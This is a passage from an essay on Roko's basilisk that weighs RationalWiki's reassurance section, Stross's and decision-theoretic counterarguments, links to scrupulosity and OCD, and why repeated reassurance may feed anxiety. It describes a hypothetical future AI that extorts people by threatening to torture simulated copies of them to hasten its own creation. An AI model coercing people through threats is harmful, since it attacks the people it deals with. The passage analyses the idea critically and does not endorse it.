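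This is less alarming if that universe was very improbable to begin with. If the starting probability was 10⁻¹², the new one is still only about 10⁻⁸. The author conceded that the same reasoning would favour any theory that fills the universe with people having the reader's thoughts, and that the effect disappears under another way of counting observers. One reply was that a simulator might punish people for neglecting any of many different goals, so there is no way to know which to pursue. According to RationalWiki's article, the AI would face a similar worry, because it couldn't rule out that it was itself in a simulation built to test whether it would torture people.

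### Decision theories and human beings

The editors also remind readers that "decision theories are not binding on humans". Their example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor called Omega either fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on what it expects the player to choose. They say a person can swear at Omega and take nothing. This is sensible advice for people who have tried to become perfect calculators of expected benefit, and it doesn't rely on any premise from LessWrong.

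This argument shows only that nobody is obliged to give in to the threat. A mugger can hurt a victim who has never heard of decision theory, so a frightened reader still needs to know whether the AI would punish them. Another comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* is more useful on that question. It points out that understanding a decision theory, however deeply, is different from implementing it. A person who has read about TDT still decides in the ordinary human way, so it is doubtful that their decision is linked to the AI's in the way the threat requires.

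The editors then compare the basilisk to a voodoo doll, which works only against true believers. The comparison is clumsy because the reader may be afraid of being a true believer. Belief in a curse can make someone ill with fear, but sticking pins in the doll does no further harm.

### Stross and the AI's ancestors

The last argument comes from Charlie Stross. Many people who expect a superintelligence think it will develop from a "seed AI", a simpler system that repeatedly improves itself. In that case, people alive today will have only a remote part in creating it. Stross compared blaming them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child.

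The woman in Stross's comparison could not have known what her descendants would do, while Roko's AI punishes only people who foresaw it. It also punishes them to influence their behaviour, whether or not they deserve it, so even a remote contribution might be worth extorting. About 150,000 people die each day, or 1.7 every second, so an AI that reasoned as Roko imagined would value a donation that brought its creation forward by one second. Stross's point is also weaker for someone who builds AI systems than for a bystander.

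This argument does not depend on TDT or on any view about copies, and it may help readers whose fear is mixed with guilt. Someone who feels personally responsible for every death before the AI arrives has greatly overestimated their own role, whatever a future AI might think of them.

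## Scrupulosity, therapy and whether reassurance helps

RationalWiki's editors didn't expect the arguments in the reassurance section to work for everybody. They say near the top that people can't always reason their way out of a fear, even when they reasoned their way into it, so they end the section with practical advice. There, in the March 2021 text of *Roko's basilisk*, they mention scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of sin or moral wrongdoing that clinicians usually class as a form of OCD.

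RationalWiki's reassurance section uses the word "scrupulosity" only once, alongside existential depression, as something therapists will probably have dealt with before. It includes no claim that any reader has either condition and no mention of OCD.

The editors also say that LessWrong users have learned odd habits of thought "without the usual social sanity checks", and advise them to compare their thinking with that of reasonable people they know. They suggest spending time in person with other people, "though possibly not philosophers", and talking about something else. For readers who know the basilisk is rubbish but are still anxious, they recommend a therapist, who they say will know how to help with an anxiety that the patient considers unreasonable. They add that there are plenty of online guides to irrational anxiety, but don't recommend any.

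A person can follow all of this without deciding anything about acausal trade, which makes it more dependable than most of the refutations. OCD has established treatments, so the editors' warning that existential depression lacks a good therapy doesn't apply to scrupulosity, though a reader could easily think it does.

### How closely the fear resembles scrupulosity

Siev, a psychologist, described scrupulosity in a 2011 guide for Massachusetts General Hospital's OCD programme. As in other forms of OCD, the patient has obsessions (recurring, distressing thoughts) and compulsions (things they do to relieve the distress). For example, someone might refuse communion for fear of dropping the wafer. The fear can also be purely secular, as in Siev's example of worrying that failing to recycle one sheet of paper makes someone a bad person.

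Religious fears often involve a judge who punishes. For *Characterizing the Multidimensional Relationship Between Spirituality and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2026), Sun, Guerra and colleagues collected four weeks of threads from Reddit's OCD forum and found 225 messages that discussed both OCD and spiritual beliefs. Of the 302 passages they marked as relevant, 143 described obsessions such as a fear of blasphemy or of going to hell, and 52 described religious rituals, most often praying, confessing and repenting. The researchers could not confirm that the people posting had OCD.

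Roko's AI is a similar kind of judge. The anthropologist Beth Singler examines the basilisk's debt to older religious arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own aims as "implicit religion", roughly religious thinking among people who don't consider themselves religious and, in this case, openly derided religion. RationalWiki's editors make the same comparison as a joke, inviting readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". One of their footnotes contains a closer parallel. Many Christian and Islamic theologians have held that people who never hear of the true religion may be saved, while those who hear of it and reject it go to Hell. Roko's AI also spares anyone who never thought about it.

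This parallel is between ideas, and most people who believe in Hell don't have scrupulosity. Siev stresses that religion doesn't cause OCD, and that obsessions tend to form around whatever matters to the patient. If the same is true here, LessWrong gave some people with OCD a new thing to fear but didn't cause their OCD. The editors' advice about odd habits of thought would then suit a reader without OCD who had taken LessWrong too seriously. A reader with OCD might follow it, lose interest in the basilisk and become afraid of something else.

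Guilt over not giving enough was part of the basilisk from the start. According to RationalWiki, the day before the basilisk post, Roko published another about how a good altruist could give everything to the cause without feeling guilty for neglecting loved ones. In the basilisk post, he suggested that the AI might punish "the least generous half" of the people working to reduce existential risk, while those who had ignored the problem enjoyed a world of plenty. So the threat was aimed at conscientious people, who could not be sure they had done enough. A donor who has to give all their disposable income can wonder whether a cup of coffee was necessary.

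The basilisk is also unusually well suited to frightening people who are afraid of their own thoughts. In the messages about spiritual obsessions, Sun and colleagues saw signs of "thought-action fusion", the belief that thinking something is as bad as doing it or makes it more likely to happen. A therapist can normally treat that belief as a mistake, but it would be true if Roko's argument were correct, because thinking about the AI would put a person at risk. Yudkowsky's first reply, which ordered readers not to think about blackmailers in detail, would have made this worse for anyone with intrusive thoughts.

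Siev explains that compulsions can be entirely mental. A patient might picture wiping a blasphemous thought off a whiteboard, or answer it with a good thought. The commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* feared having already thought about the subject in too much detail, and may have been doing something similar when they went back over those thoughts. RationalWiki's editors report that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them. In someone with OCD this could also become a ritual, though a person who believed the argument might do it for practical reasons.

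The resemblance is weaker for later versions of the basilisk. The only goal of Horosphere's AI is to exist, and whether anyone is good is irrelevant to that goal. A person who fears it is afraid of being hurt and may feel no guilt. They could still have OCD, but "scrupulosity" isn't the obvious name for it.

Fear of the basilisk is also not always a symptom of a disorder. Most respondents to the 2016 survey who had worried about the basilisk had never worried for more than an hour, so we can learn little about them from the link the survey found between OCD and anxiety about it. Someone who believes Roko's argument is afraid because they think they are in danger, and they may only need to be shown the mistake in it.

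Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, lists four reasons why a person might keep thinking about acausal extortion. The topic may really be important, or they may just find it interesting. They may be caught in a spiral of anxiety that no longer has much to do with the question, or they may be anxious for an unrelated reason and have attached the feeling to this topic. Raemon thinks the last two are more likely in anyone who is distressed, but admits that it is hard for the person to tell. Of the four, the spiral most resembles OCD. Raemon also guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. Even as an offhand estimate, this is a good reason for people not to diagnose themselves with scrupulosity because they saw the term on a wiki.

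### Why more answers may not help

In OCD, what clinicians call reassurance seeking works like any other compulsion, bringing short relief and keeping the fear going. Suppose a woman with scrupulosity is afraid that she has blasphemed. She asks a priest, who says she hasn't, and she feels better. The next day she wonders whether she described the thought accurately, so she goes back. The relief makes her more likely to ask again, and she never finds out that the anxiety would have faded without an answer.

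Exposure and response prevention (ERP) is meant to break this pattern. The patient faces a feared thought or situation, usually starting with a mild one, without performing the usual ritual. With practice, they learn that they can bear the anxiety and that it tends to subside by itself. A therapist can't prove that God isn't angry, so the patient also has to learn to live with uncertainty. Siev lists ERP among the first-line treatments for OCD, along with certain antidepressants, and considers it appropriate for scrupulosity.

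An exercise for someone afraid of the basilisk might be to write down "A future AI might punish me, and I will never know for sure", and then not look up reasons why it won't. Nobody appears to have tested this. In 2014 a LessWrong user jokingly suggested a similar exercise, typing statements designed to provoke every conceivable god and future AI and then observing that nothing happened.

Treatment would not require a patient to give up an interest in AI or decision theory. Siev similarly tells religious patients, who often worry about seeing a therapist of another faith, that they don't have to sin but may have to accept small risks of sin that other members of their religion accept every day. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live normal lives without worrying about extortion. A frightened LessWrong user could aim to be like them, which may be easier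 to accept than being told the whole subject is nonsense.

By this account, the reassurance section could do harm. A reader can reread its long list of refutations whenever the fear returns. The editors also invite anyone who needs more help to ask on the article's talk page, and set no limit on how often. Some of the arguments also give the reader something new to check. For example, a nervous reader who is told that an AI won't threaten people who refuse to give in may keep testing whether they have really refused.

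Raemon has seen this happen on LessWrong, where by 2023 a new user afraid of acausal extortion was posting about it roughly once a month. Other users had often explained why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer had replied with a special case the explanation didn't cover. Raemon concluded that "no amount of explanation is really satisfying" to these people, and that worrying about the question mostly strengthens the anxiety.

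*Is acausal extortion possible?*, an undated question from a new LessWrong user, shows how a fear can persist after a successful refutation. The user accepted that a human can't model a superintelligence well enough for it to blackmail them. They then imagined an alien that controls a superintelligence and is simple enough for a human to model, and rejected each of the usual objections to this scenario. They considered refusing to give in, but asked how anyone could be confident that all of their countless copies would keep refusing. They thought the many-gods objection meant only that they would be tortured whatever they did. The user ends by asking for criticism and for advice on how to stop feeling anxious.

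The user was wrong about the many-gods objection, which doesn't imply that anybody will be tortured. But they had noticed a real limit to how much it can reassure frightened readers, who want to hear that they are safe. The objection only removes the reason to obey any particular AI.

Even a text meant to comfort people can give them new fears. Andrew Critch wrote *Acausal normalcy* partly to reassure readers that acausal trade contains no powerful information hazards. He argued that distant civilisations would reason about one another with short proofs instead of expensive simulations. The commenter who had worried for ten months found this idea "a bit more scary", presumably because a threat that needs no simulation seems easier to make. In the comments on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the same person wrote that they had been trying to confront their fear by reading several pages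 on the subject and now felt "somewhat stuck". They agreed with Raemon that their anxiety had been feeding itself. Someone who reads such pages to find out why they are safe is also seeking reassurance, even if the reading looks like exposure.

Raemon suggests sleep, exercise, finding something else interesting to think about, and seeing a therapist. For people whose friends have been dismissive, Raemon also offers a script for asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, to understand it well enough to move on. This is still reassurance, but it has an end, unlike the invitation to RationalWiki's talk page. One commenter objected that a frightened person may resent being told to move on without an argument about the threat itself. Raemon had also included Yudkowsky's argument, so they mainly disagreed about what to do once the person has heard it.

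Some of RationalWiki's weaker arguments look better as advice. Telling people that they needn't keep track of every danger they can't rule out doesn't answer Roko's calculation, but patients in ERP have to learn something very similar. Sun and colleagues found that users helped by faith often said it encouraged them to accept uncertainty, which clinicians also advise.

### Whether the section helped

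The clinical objection applies to people who keep asking after getting an answer. Many readers in early 2013 had never received one, because the ban had left Roko's argument unexplained on LessWrong, as the site's own page, *Roko's basilisk*, acknowledges. A reader who knew only that Yudkowsky had reacted with alarm could reasonably conclude that he believed in the threat. Learning that he didn't, and why, would have been new information. Even a person with OCD needs to be told this once, and a therapist who had never heard of the basilisk was unlikely to be able to tell them.

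This defence became weaker after October 2015, when LessWrong published its own explanation. It also doesn't justify the open invitation to ask for more. But the editors sent readers to therapists, which many people who answer frightened strangers online don't think to do. They could have improved the section by putting that advice first, since a reader seeking certainty may dwell on the twelve conditions and never reach the end.

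There is very little evidence about what happened to the section's readers. The emails to Gerard stopped, but that doesn't show whether the people who had written to him felt better. The RationalWiki editor who called the section a distillation of what had helped people was describing advice given before or while the section was being written. The editor didn't say how many people that advice had helped or for how long. The only other evidence in the section is the link to Kruel's guide.

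Horosphere is a recent example of someone whom explanations did not reassure. Horosphere asked LessWrong users for counterarguments, then went through the replies in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, posted on 26 April 2026, and found none decisive. The post puts the burden of proof on "those asserting that the basilisk will not torture me". One commenter took this as a demand for proof that the threat was absolutely impossible, which nobody can give. Horosphere also suspected that Yudkowsky might have claimed to know of further objections just to comfort people. Further reassurance from him would do little for a reader who suspects this.

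Horosphere defends the basilisk as an argument and doesn't regard the fear as baseless, so the case is closer to belief than to the anxiety RationalWiki's editors had in mind. It would be wrong to infer that Horosphere has OCD. The replies also came from LessWrong users, although they made many of the same points as the reassurance section.

Horosphere and Raemon's monthly newcomers are probably unrepresentative, because people who are still afraid have more reason to post than people who have calmed down. Raemon had never seen anyone go from being really worried to not being worried, and asked to hear from people who had. However, a moderator would be unlikely to notice recoveries if most people recovered by losing interest, and would have no record of someone who read RationalWiki's section in 2013, felt better and closed the page.
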